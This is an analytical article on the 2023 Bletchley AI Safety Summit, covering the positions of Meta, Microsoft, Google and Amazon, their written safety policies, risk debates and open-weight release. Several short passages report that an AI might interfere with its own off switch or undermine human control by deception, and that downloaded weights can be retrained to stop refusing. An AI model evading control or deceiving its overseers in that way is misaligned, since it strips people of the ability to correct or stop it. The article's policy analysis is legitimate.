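# Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon executives at the 2023 Bletchley Park AI summit

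## The summit, the executives and their companies' written policies

The AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site in England. The British government, under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, brought together ministers, AI companies, academics and civil society groups for the first global summit on the risks of the most advanced AI. About 150 people attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they recognised these risks and promised to work together on them.

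Four of the largest technology companies took part in the summit: Meta, Microsoft, Google, and Amazon through its cloud-computing arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Three disputes that autumn concerned them directly: whether to worry more about harms AI was already causing or about a future catastrophe, whether companies should publish powerful models for anyone to download, and how far governments should test models before companies release them.

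In *AI's Mythos Moment*, a May 2026 episode of Tools and Weapons, the podcast hosted by Microsoft's Brad Smith, Sunak traced the idea for the summit to a visit to Downing Street by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They told him that their technology was improving faster than they had expected, and that political leaders would have to deal with the risks. Of the four big companies, only Google, which owns DeepMind, had one of its own executives at the meeting. Sunak's advisers then visited capitals and companies, and Smith remembers meeting them at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond.

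### What the summit covered, and how it ran

The UK government limited the summit to *frontier AI*. The introduction to its *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. At the time, these were chiefly the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which are the examples in the government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*.

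Officials chose to concentrate on two dangers: misuse, such as using a model to prepare a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. At its worst, loss of control is an *existential risk*, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Officials left misinformation, bias and mass automation mostly to existing forums such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, though they insisted that they did not mean to minimise these problems. Much of what they left to those forums falls under *near-term harms*, which are harms that existing AI systems cause or soon could, such as election disinformation, fraud and bias. An executive who came to Bletchley to talk about elections was therefore raising a subject that the hosts had largely left to others.

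The programme for the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists eight roundtables on the first day. One covered election disruption, bias, crime and inequality. Three more dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control. In the other four, people from all sectors discussed what AI developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do.

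Sunak chaired two sessions on the smaller second day, which The National's *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (2023) described that week. The first brought together a few governments and international bodies to discuss priorities for the next five years. Companies, academics and civil society joined the second, on what to do in the coming year. It mainly covered *pre-deployment testing*, the evaluation of a model for dangerous capabilities before its developer releases it. Afterwards the UK government issued a chair's statement, *Safety Testing* (2023) (the *testing statement* from here on), with a list of the governments and companies that had taken part. The list includes AWS, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but not China. Sunak also launched Britain's *AI safety institute*, now called the AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

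The public could watch the keynote speeches on a livestream, but the discussions were closed, and most of what people said in them is lost. The chairs of the first day's roundtables wrote up the main points in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) and named only themselves. The overall summary records a debate about the possible safety risks of open-source models and their possible benefits for innovation and transparency, but does not identify who took which side.

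Even the record of who attended is patchy. The list of confirmed attendees for the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) includes only organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 industry bodies on it, half of them headquartered in the United States. When a member of parliament asked for individuals' names, Bhatti's written answer for the technology department, *AI Safety Summit* (2024), referred back to that list and promised a more detailed one in due course. Evidence of the executives' positions therefore has to come from interviews, company documents and later recollections rather than transcripts.

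### The four companies' representatives

Meta's executive at the summit was Sir Nick Clegg, its President of Global Affairs and a former British deputy prime minister. A photograph shows him speaking at a roundtable on international priorities up to 2028, chaired by Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister. Dowden's second-day summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), is mostly about opportunities, skills and public trust, and does not show which of its points came from Clegg.

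Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, is a better witness. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he counted Meta among the optimists about AI and recalled that it made its case "in force", with Clegg making the political argument and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, the scientific one. Martin places himself between the optimists and those who fear extinction, so he is only partly an opponent of the people he calls optimists. Clegg left Meta in 2025.

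Brad Smith was Microsoft's Vice Chair and President at the time of the summit, and he still spoke as a leader of the company in 2026. His account of Bletchley is the most detailed of the four. On the podcast Tools and Weapons, he recalled a "big tent" on the first day and a smaller second day, when Sunak chaired an afternoon roundtable of government and technology leaders. Just before it started, Sunak walked the technology executives around the wartime exhibits. The account is good evidence that Smith was there and of how the day went, but weaker evidence of what he argued, because he was speaking two and a half years later, on his company's podcast, to a guest who by then advised both Microsoft and Anthropic.

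Amazon sent Adam Selipsky, who was chief executive of AWS until he left in 2024. Faegre Drinker's *Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a law firm notice, names him and Smith among those present. Unlike Clegg and Smith, Selipsky ran a business, and policy was not his main job. AWS sells computing and, through a service called Bedrock, access to other companies' AI models. InformationWeek's *Selipsky at AWS re:Invent on Securing Data in the GenAI World* reported that he mentioned the summit a few weeks later at re:Invent, the annual AWS conference in Las Vegas. He told the audience that he had joined Sunak "to discuss new approaches", including the new institute. In the same speech he assured customers that Bedrock would keep their data private. His remarks on safety were part of a sales talk, which doesn't make them insincere, but they give little basis for working out a position.

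The government listed Google and Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory in London, as separate organisations. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, attended for the laboratory. James Manyika, then Google's senior vice president for research, technology and society, probably attended for the parent company. On the morning of the summit, Carter, in *UK AI Summit*, cited a report in *The Telegraph* that Google would probably send its head of technology and society, which fits Manyika's job. Neff (2023), in *AI Safety Summit Diary*, describes a reception at DeepMind's London headquarters on the eve of the summit where Manyika and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, gave speeches. Neither account confirms that he was at Bletchley. He is still at Google and is now President for Research, Labs, Technology & Society, according to ITU's *Commissioner — James Manyika*.

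Some accounts of Google's position instead cite Kent Walker, whom Duffy, of the Council on Foreign Relations, identifies as President of Global Affairs at Google and Alphabet. Walker's public statements are good evidence of Google's policy line, but no known source places him at the summit, so they are not evidence of what ministers heard from Google there.

The UK government's press notice for the new institute, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, shows the same split. Clegg, Smith and Selipsky each welcomed the institute in a statement. The only statement from the Google side came from Hassabis.

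### The written policies

There is firmer ground in what the companies wrote down. Before the summit the government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas, which it listed in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023):

- responsible capability scaling, meaning how a company manages risk as its models become more capable
- model evaluations and *red teaming*, which is testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harmful things
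- reporting on models and sharing information with governments and users
- security controls, including protection for *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model (whoever holds them can run and alter it)
- a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- identifiers that mark material as AI-generated
- research on the risks that AI poses
- preventing and monitoring misuse of models
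- controls and audits of training data

Seven companies replied: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their safety policies came out on 27 October 2023, five days before the summit. DeepMind replied for Google, so Google's written position in this exercise is DeepMind's.

Two of the nine areas, open release and scaling, divided the companies more than the rest. *Open release* means publishing a model's weights, under a licence, for others to download, run and modify, and a company that does this gives up much of its control over security and misuse. Scaling was hard because in October 2023 only Anthropic had a policy for it. Companies later published such policies as *frontier safety frameworks*, which set out the safeguards that each dangerous capability triggers.

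On the same day, the government published its own catalogue of 42 good practices across the nine areas. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored the companies' replies against it in a rapid review led from the University of Cambridge. The 15 scorers had backgrounds in AI safety, regulation, security and forecasting. For each practice, a company got 2 points if its document met it, 1 if it may have met it and 0 if it did not, for a maximum of 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The review did not cover Inflection.

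| Company | Score | Did well on | Lost most on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | scaling policy | controls on training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | internal approval for research data | scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | security controls | scaling, where it pointed to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | safety research | scaling policy still unpublished |
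| Amazon | 58% | physical security of data centres | reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | research on risks | securing weights and preventing misuse |

Microsoft's 75% is 63 points out of 84, and OpenAI's 74% is about 62. A single practice marked "maybe" instead of "meets" would account for the difference, so the order of the companies in the middle isn't a reliable ranking. Amazon, at about 49 points, and Meta, at about 40, are too far behind for that to explain the gap. Amazon's short reply didn't mention model cards (the standard fact sheets about a model) or commit to outside audits. Meta's low score had much to do with its preference for open release.

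No company met the practice of inviting outsiders to examine its training data or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly in the worst case. All six met the practice "conduct research to advance AI safety", so the reviewers suspected that officials had worded it too loosely.

The scorers graded the companies' documents, not their conduct, so a score can understate or overstate what a company does. Anthropic lost points partly because it seems to have mistaken a question about training data for one about user data, so its answer doesn't show how it handles training data. Amazon may also have done things it didn't write down. Conversely, a company could earn points for a well-written policy without following it. The scheme also gives all 42 practices equal weight, regardless of how much each would do to prevent a disaster.

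Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, thought the companies were being asked for too little. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, he judged that of the companies' policies "none are close to adequate", and he would have given every company an F. He believes any technical work that brings such AI closer carries an unacceptable risk, and he wants an indefinite pause. His grade depends on that premise, under which it is hard to see what policy short of stopping could have passed.

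Separately, Soares considered it a glaring omission that the government had not asked the companies for any independent assessment of risk. He argued that what matters is how companies behave, and that every company will report that it is being careful enough. He proposed that panels of independent actuaries estimate how much risk each company imposes.

Soares had only skimmed the policies. Matthew Gray, a MIRI colleague who contributed to the same piece, read them more closely and disagreed with him about DeepMind and Microsoft, which the Cambridge scorers had tied. Gray put DeepMind far ahead, in part because Microsoft never mentioned biological or nuclear dangers, and persuaded Soares to move DeepMind above Microsoft in his own ranking. Companies could evidently tie on the government's checklist while worrying about different dangers. Soares, Gray and the Cambridge group all placed Amazon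 second to last and Meta last, although Soares and Gray were judging whether the policies were any good and the Cambridge scorers only whether they matched the government's list.

Gray doubted that anyone could learn much more from the documents alone. One company offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, and Gray could not see what to conclude from that. There was little to evaluate unless a company openly resisted the questions or gave a plainly bad answer, and judging a company properly would mean looking at its track record and other public statements.

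## Present harms against existential risk

The executives spoke more openly in interviews about which risks worried them than their companies did in written policies, and Clegg was the bluntest. At an event in London just before the summit, he compared alarm about AI to earlier "moral panics" about video games, radio, the bicycle and the internet. He also complained of a "Dutch auction" in which critics competed to offer the most outlandish account of AI going wrong (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears to ...*). Clegg said that people had expected ten years earlier that automated vehicles would replace all truck drivers by 2023, yet the United States was short of drivers.

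Clegg had made the technical part of this argument in July, when Meta released its Llama 2 language model. He told the BBC that many existential warnings "relate to models that don't currently exist", meaning AI that has autonomy, thinks for itself and can reproduce itself (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually ...*). He said the models Meta was releasing were "quite stupid" in many ways, and that they guessed the next word and had no autonomous intelligence.

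On the morning the summit opened, Meta's Nick Clegg told BBC radio that industry and governments needed to cooperate "right now" on generative AI's role in the next year's elections, according to LBC's *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns* (2023). He called the summit a "worthwhile endeavour" but didn't want speculative predictions to crowd out "proximate challenges".

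### Testing Clegg's argument

Clegg never laid the argument out in one place. Put together, his remarks run roughly like this:

1. Existential warnings are about AI that acts autonomously and can reproduce itself.
2. No such AI exists, and today's models only predict text.
3. People have panicked about new technologies before, and the panics came to nothing.
4. Elections are due next year, and generative AI is already in wide use.
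5. Governments can attend to only so much, so they should deal with the elections first.

Step 2 was a fair description of 2023. The summit's roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, reached much the same view. According to the UK government's summary of that session, current systems posed no existential risk, needed human prompting, generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal over time, and could do little in the real world.

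But the roundtable expected future models to improve on these weaknesses. According to its summary, it was unclear whether anyone could ever develop systems that would substantially evade human control, and there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems. The participants also discussed restricting or pausing some frontier development in the near term.

Clegg's argument that this can wait because no such model exists needs another premise, that governments would still have time to prepare once such models were in sight. Nothing in these interviews supplies it. His claim about the models of 2023 supports conclusions about those models, such as that Llama 2 was not going to take over the world, but it is very little evidence about the successors that developers were already working on. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) expressed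 the hope that the laboratory's next generation of models would manage complex tasks involving memory, planning and outside tools. The roundtable had been reassured partly by the absence of planning.

Clegg's historical comparison is also weak, because he lists only false alarms and leaves out the ones that proved right. The truck driver example is better, because it shows that people can badly misjudge how soon a technology will arrive. That is a reason to doubt confident timelines, including confident predictions that a danger is far off.

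The stronger parts of Clegg's case for putting elections first concern timing and attention. Elections have fixed dates, and safeguards that arrive afterward are useless. He also had some grounds for worrying about attention, since elections shared a single roundtable at the summit with several other present harms. Dowden, replying on the BBC, agreed that Clegg was right to raise elections but said governments also had to be "mindful of the longer-term risks". Governments can work on both, so Clegg's case depends on how much one kind of work takes from the other, and he offered no evidence on that.

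Each side also questioned the other's motives. Meta had just released Llama 2 for free, so it had an interest in people believing that current models were harmless. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, suspected the motives of those warning about existential risk. He told an Australian newspaper that many large companies would find it convenient not to compete with open-source models. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. As Hogg reports the exchange, neither man's point settles whether the threat is real.

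### Critics who wanted present harms first

Trade unions and civil society groups also wanted governments to start with present harms. Computer Weekly reported after the first day that many of them considered the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it focused on speculative risks rather than the damage AI was already doing. They also objected that the organisers had excluded workers and let big technology companies dominate, a complaint that applies equally to Meta.

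Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the roundtable on AI in society. Its summary, published by the UK government, describes the risks of known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". Here, "existential" refers to the loss of democracy and rights, not human extinction. Participants wanted governments to apply existing rules on privacy, liability and intellectual property, and to test models' effects on society in the settings where people use them.

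Clegg and these critics agreed that present harms should come before existential risk, but on little else. In his election example, outsiders misuse AI and Meta helps to stop them. The critics' list includes harms from the companies' own products and market power. Clegg preferred regulating particular uses of AI to micromanaging the technology by law. After the first day's closed sessions, Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, wanted to "regulate as fast as we can" and compared the companies' accounts of their safety policies to schoolchildren marking their own homework.

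### Smith's safety brakes

Brad Smith accepted a premise close to Clegg's but drew a different conclusion. In an interview four weeks after the summit, he said he saw no existential threat to humanity from AI "over the next decade", then added, "let's solve this problem before the problem arrives" (Deschamps, 2023, *AI won't pose immediate existential threat but 'safety brakes' needed*). He proposed "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as electricity grids, water systems and traffic, modelled on the emergency brakes in lifts, school buses and high-speed trains.

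In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, covered by GeekWire, Smith had said that the design of such brakes would vary from system to system. Every brake, however, should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate the AI when it behaves in unintended ways.

Suppose an electricity company lets an AI system balance supply across its grid. The brake would need a monitor, separate from the AI, that compares the AI's instructions with limits that engineers set in advance, and a way to cut the AI off when an instruction breaches those limits. Human operators or simpler control software would have to take over at that moment, because a grid can't stop.

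Detecting when an AI system needs the brake is hard. Lift engineers know what a falling lift looks like, but nobody can list in advance every way a general-purpose AI system might misbehave. A brake also works only if the AI does not interfere with it. Smith reasoned from films about technology threatening humanity, which he said all end with people turning the technology off. Researchers who worry about loss of control have in mind a system that people cannot turn off. Microsoft now tracks that danger. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control, for instance by deception, until nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down. At Bletchley, the scientists' roundtable had asked for "non-removable off switches", a version of Smith's brake that also addresses interference by the AI.

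Microsoft also lists loss of control among the capabilities it believes could emerge in the short to medium term. This is in tension with Smith's forecast of a decade without existential danger, but does not flatly contradict it. The company describes the stakes as national security and public safety, and a serious loss of control could fall well short of extinction.

### Google's future risks and Amazon's baseline

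Google DeepMind gave the most space to future dangers. It wrote in its reply to the government that future systems could plausibly carry out cyberattacks, deceive people in conversation, manipulate them into harmful acts or help to develop biological and chemical weapons. It also named failures of *alignment*, in which a model causes harm nobody intended because it doesn't behave as its developers wanted. It thought the safeguards it was preparing were unlikely to be necessary for the models of the day but wanted to build them in advance, the same reasoning Smith had applied to a shorter list of dangers.

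Google's own senior executive, Manyika (2024), names factual errors, bias, toxicity, misuse, election misinformation and changes in the labour market as risks in *Google's SVP of research, technology and society*, but does not mention extinction or loss of control. It is a short opinion piece for a business magazine, so the omission may reflect the audience. Still, read alone, it would place Google much closer to Clegg's position than DeepMind's document does.

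Amazon told the UK government that it assessed its Titan language models against a baseline, for example by asking whether a model made harm by a malicious actor more likely or more severe than "access to the internet alone" would. It concluded that, by that test, Titan added no safety risk.

Developers use the term *uplift* for how much a model raises people's success rate at a task compared with using only the internet. In a hypothetical study, 2 of 100 people produce a workable plan for an attack with only the internet, and another 100 try with the internet and the model. If 2 of them succeed, the model has added nothing, however alarming some of its answers look. If 5 succeed, the uplift is 3 percentage points. The comparison is sensible because it stops people from blaming a model for repeating information found in any library. But rare successes are hard to measure. With groups of this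 size, the gap between 2 and 5 could easily be chance, so a study that finds no uplift may have been too small to detect it.

A comparison with a malicious actor also leaves out unintended harm, such as bad medical advice or a failure of alignment. It can miss the effect of scale too. Anyone with internet access can write one fraudulent email, so a test of whether people can do the task might show no uplift from a model that writes a million of them. Amazon tested Titan separately for fairness, privacy, truthfulness and other qualities, but its reply included no figures for the comparison with a malicious actor, and the result applied only to Titan. AWS was also selling access to Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2 through Bedrock. The Bletchley roundtable on misuse judged that the best models of the day, GPT-4 and its equivalents, already made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated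 people.

The companies' tests did not closely match their stated worries. DeepMind's tests of its deployed language models concentrated on content safety, fairness and inclusion, and it was still developing tests for biological, cyber, manipulation and self-replication capabilities. Gray noticed that Microsoft's reply never mentioned biological or nuclear dangers. Meta had specifically tested whether Llama 2 could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, even though its executive was mocking the alarm. Meta's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) called the findings "marginal" and said the company had mitigated them.

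Meta gave no baseline or numbers in that passage, so it is hard to know what "marginal" means, but the word allows for some uplift, whereas Amazon reported none. Most of Meta's other testing concerned everyday abuse: criminal activity, hateful or harmful content, and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. Meta also made the model available to more than 2,500 hackers at the DEF CON convention in Las Vegas that August.

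### AI in the 2024 elections

A year after his warning, Clegg (2024) wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that the feared wave of deepfakes and AI-enabled disinformation had not materialised "in a significant way". During that year's major elections, AI content about politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's services. Generative AI made covert influence campaigns only slightly more productive. In the month before the US election, Meta's image generator blocked 590,000 requests for pictures of Donald Trump, JD Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and Joe Biden.

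These are a company's figures about its own platforms. The 1% counts only content that fact-checkers checked and recognised as AI-made, so it misses anything they didn't check or spot. It also doesn't measure influence, since one convincing, well-timed fake could matter more than thousands of dull ones. Clegg noted that influence operations had moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards. Carrier Management (2024) reported that outside misinformation experts also thought AI content had so far failed to sway public opinion significantly, and that people had quickly debunked well-known fakes, including one of Biden's voice.

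Preparation may have helped. In February 2024 Meta and dozens of other companies signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections, the sort of cooperation Clegg had asked for, and the refused images show that people did try to make such content. But the influence campaigns gained little even where they did use AI, which suggests that the danger was smaller than many had feared. Clegg had called for preparation and had not predicted a disaster, so the outcome doesn't refute him. It does weaken the contrast he drew between solid near-term risks and speculative distant ones, because in November 2023 the effect of AI on the next year's elections was also speculative.

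### What the companies now treat as severe

The companies' own lists of dangers have since moved towards the summit's agenda. By December 2025 twelve AI developers had published frontier safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and all four companies discussed here were among them. Meta's framework is bound up with its case for publishing weights. The other three track these risks:

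| Risk | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | yes | yes | yes |
| Cyberattacks | yes | yes | yes |
| AI that automates AI research | yes, as part of "advanced autonomy" | yes | yes |
| Loss of control or misalignment | yes, but no thresholds yet | yes | no separate category |
| Harmful manipulation | yes, but no thresholds yet | yes | no |

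The companies differ on how capable a model must be before extra safeguards apply. Amazon's threshold for weapons of mass destruction is a model that would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy one. Microsoft requires further review and safeguards sooner, for instance when a model gives someone with a general scientific education meaningful help with a known threat. Both promise not to deploy a model whose risks they cannot control, and Microsoft also promises to pause development.

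Microsoft added loss of control and harmful manipulation only in February 2026. According to its change log, the revision followed new rules in the European Union, New York and California. The additions may therefore reflect regulators' expectations more than any new fear among Microsoft's leaders. Amazon still thinks of AI mainly as a tool that people use. Even its category for automated AI research exists because such research could speed up the development of models that pose weapons, cyber or other severe risks. Amazon warned in 2023 that "capability does not necessarily correlate with risk", but it has since built its framework around capability thresholds.

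Amazon's baseline has since spread to other companies. Microsoft considers how much a model helps an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other developers' downloadable models. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes similar reasoning that if other public models are as capable and have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. That may well be true of a single release, but if each new model helps attackers only slightly more than the last, every one can pass the test while the total help available to attackers keeps growing.

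These frameworks mostly exclude bias, misinformation and similar harms, which all three companies handle through wider responsible AI programmes. The companies therefore no longer weigh the two kinds of risk against each other in a single list. The rules that can stop a release are in the frameworks for severe risks.

By May 2026 Smith's main concern had shifted to cyberattacks. Anthropic had held back general release of a model called Mythos because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Afterwards, on the podcast Tools and Weapons, Smith told Sunak that people had often started by worrying about bioweapons, "not inappropriately", but that "the real issue is cyberattacks". He argued that far more people attempt cyberattacks every day than try to make viruses or nuclear weapons.

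That is an argument about frequency. If thousands of people are already attempting something, a tool that makes each attempt a little more likely to succeed will do damage soon and often. Biological risk could still be large, since one engineered pandemic could do more harm than a great many cyberattacks, and Smith remarked that a pandemic once a century was more than enough. Microsoft also continued to discuss the subject, and a few weeks later its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, published a post on strengthening biosecurity. The industry agrees with Smith on cyber risk. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI founded in 2023, names advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its framework, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

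Cyberattacks fall on both sides of the 2023 debate, because they are a present harm that could also become catastrophic. Sunak told Smith that Britain already faced them on an industrial scale and that AI was making them easier to automate. He worried most about utilities and smaller financial institutions, which have little experience investing in the best defences. The safety brakes that Smith proposed in 2023 would protect a utility from a fault in its own AI but do little against an attacker whose AI runs somewhere else.

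## Open release of model weights

An attacker needs a copy of an AI model's weights to run it on machines that no company monitors. Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 for free more than three months before the summit, while the strongest models from Google, Amazon and Microsoft's partner OpenAI remained on company servers.

### What happened when Meta published Llama 2

*LLAMA 2* (2023), by Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta, describes the three model sizes the company released, with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Each came as a base model, which only continues text, and as a chat model, which Meta trained further to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests. To download the files, users gave Meta their contact details and accepted a licence. At two bytes per weight, the largest model takes up about 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Training it took about 1.7 million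 hours of processor time.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* let users run, copy, alter and redistribute the model free of charge, as long as they passed on the licence with it. But any company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed Meta's permission, and nobody could use the model or its output to improve a rival language model. Fortune (2023) described such terms as an "ironic off note" because Meta had heavily advertised the model as open source. Many people now call such models *open-weight* instead.

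Meta's acceptable use policy banned many activities, including terrorism, weapons development, malware, fraud and disinformation. Meta could end the licence of anyone who broke the rules, and they then had to delete the model. But the files send nothing back to Meta, so it relied on other people to report violations, partly through an email address. Reporting might work against a company that breaks the terms in public, but it is little use against a fraudster working at home.

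When a company offers a model only through its own servers, users send requests and receive answers but never get the weights. The company can keep records, block requests, close accounts, and change or withdraw the model for everybody at once. Someone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model on examples of harmful answers until it stops refusing, or start from the base model, which was never trained to refuse. If Meta discovers a dangerous ability after releasing a model, it can publish a corrected version, but it can't change or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

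### Meta's case for openness

In its reply to the UK government, Meta (2023) argued that openness makes AI safer, because thousands of outside contributors can find risks sooner than one company and help fix them. Touvron and colleagues also expected open release to spread expertise beyond the big technology companies and let small businesses build on models they couldn't afford to train. Clegg made the same argument about power in 2024, when he objected to leaving AI in the "clammy hands" of a few companies.

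Clegg told people who feared misuse that the models were too weak to be dangerous. LBC's *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023) reported his dispute with Dame Wendy Hall, co-chair of the government's AI review, who had compared releasing Llama 2 to "giving people a template to build a nuclear bomb". Clegg called that "complete hyperbole". He said that 350 people had stress-tested the models over several months, and that the industry could no longer choose whether open models would exist, because developers were already releasing them all the time.

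The scores in Meta's own paper support his view that the models were weak. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, the largest Llama 2 scored 68.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. On HumanEval, a programming test, they scored 29.9% and 67.0%. Meta's weapons tests, with their "marginal" findings, also support his view, though less precisely.

In its reply to the government, Meta wrote that "Not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences", but it did not explain how it would tell which ones were. It had also just delayed the release of a fourth size of Llama 2, with 34 billion weights, because Touvron and colleagues had not had enough time for red teaming. So Meta and its critics disagreed more about which models to withhold, and who should decide, than about whether to withhold any.

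### No way to take a model back

At Bletchley, the roundtable on unpredictable advances, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, accepted that open models help research and transparency. But according to the UK government's summary, an open model with dangerous capabilities cannot be withdrawn once it has been released. In its guidance to companies, the government said that open access to low-risk models could improve safety through public scrutiny. For higher-risk models, it said, providing access through the developer's servers gave developers far more ways to deal with misuse, because they could see how people used a model, control its safeguards, and update it or roll it back.

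This objection affects some of Meta's arguments more than others. The claim that the models were too weak stops holding once the models improve. Outside scrutiny can find faults in a model of any strength, but it is less useful as a safeguard when the model is dangerous. In ordinary open-source software, someone finds a flaw, the maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because the flaw puts them at risk. With a dangerous model, the users of most concern want the flaw, so they will keep the old copy.

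As models improve, the argument about power gets stronger because there is more power to share, but so does the case against it, because the people who receive that power include criminals and hostile states. Clegg's T-junction argument can justify releasing a model no better than the open ones already available, but not one better than all of them. The scientists at the roundtable probably had something like this in mind when they concluded that people should discuss open and closed release "not too heatedly" and that model size mattered.

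Meta also lost points because of its openness in the Cambridge-led review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. Some of the loss on securing weights and preventing misuse was unavoidable, because a company that releases its weights can't earn credit for keeping them secret or monitoring how people use them.

But Meta also lost points that it could have kept. Its entire answer on monitoring for misuse was "See response above", which referred to a section about user feedback, bug reports and the benefits of openness. Meta ran its own AI assistant and could have monitored it for misuse as closely as any rival could. It did better on weights it had not released, promising to limit access to staff who needed it and to guard against insiders, though it gave few details.

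### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

Microsoft and Amazon both earned money by offering Llama 2 to their cloud customers, but they did not adopt Meta's open approach. Microsoft's leading models came from OpenAI and stayed closed. Amazon let only selected customers preview the text models in its Titan family and kept the weights private.

In its reply to the UK government, Microsoft (2023) said it had switched on a content safety filter by default for the copies of Llama 2 it hosted, to catch both deliberate misuse and the model's mistakes. Amazon told the government that it filtered the inputs and outputs of models on Bedrock and could suspend customers who repeatedly broke the rules. It might also share anonymised totals of apparent violations with the companies whose models it hosted.

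A cloud customer using Llama 2 therefore faced controls much like those on a closed model, and Meta could regain a little of the oversight it had given up. But these controls covered only the hosted copies, and anyone could avoid them by downloading the same weights from Meta.

Microsoft also supported an international licensing regime for developing and deploying highly capable frontier models. It did not say how this would apply to open release, but a regulator that licenses deployment would presumably want to decide before the weights are released, because it could not control who deployed the model afterwards.

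Google DeepMind wanted strong security so that models with dangerous capabilities "do not irreversibly proliferate". Its concern was theft, but a published copy is as hard to get back as a stolen one. For riskier future models, it was also considering tracking every deployment, including altered versions, so that it could undo them, which it couldn't do with a model that anyone can download. Google has since separated its open and closed models by capability. It has published the weights of its smaller Gemma models since February 2024, while its leading Gemini models remain closed.

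### Meta's line in 2025

In February 2025, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* set out which models the company would withhold (Meta, 2025). The framework starts from catastrophes Meta wants to prevent, involving cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and describes *threat scenarios* that could lead to them. In one scenario, an AI system carries out an entire cyberattack on a well-defended company, cheaply or quickly. Meta sorts each model by how much it would help someone carry out such a scenario.

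| Risk level | What the model would do | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | give no significant help with a threat scenario | releases it |
| High | give significant help, but not enough to carry out the scenario | withholds it, limits access to a core research team and tries to reduce the risk |
| Critical | uniquely enable someone to carry out the scenario, in a way Meta cannot prevent | stops development and limits access to a few experts |

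This was a real change from 2023, when Meta had said only that some models were unsuitable. But the line between moderate and high is still vague. Meta acknowledged that evaluations could not yet measure uplift definitively, so its senior staff make the final judgment, and they work for a company that wants to release models.

Under the framework's rules for reducing risk, Meta can add safeguards to a high-risk model until it counts as moderate risk, and then release it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may reduce the risk enough if the model stays on a server, but people who download the weights can undo that training. The same model could therefore be moderate risk on a server and high risk once its weights are released. Meta promised that its tests would take account of how it planned to release a model and how others might enhance it. The framework's value for open models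 depends largely on how strictly Meta keeps that promise.

The word "uniquely" is another weak point, because if a rival's model already lets someone carry out an attack, Meta's model doesn't uniquely enable it, however dangerous it is. In the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta changed the test to whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. Meta also added loss of control to the risks covered and promised to update its published risk report whenever it moves a model from closed to open release.

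### From Llama to Muse

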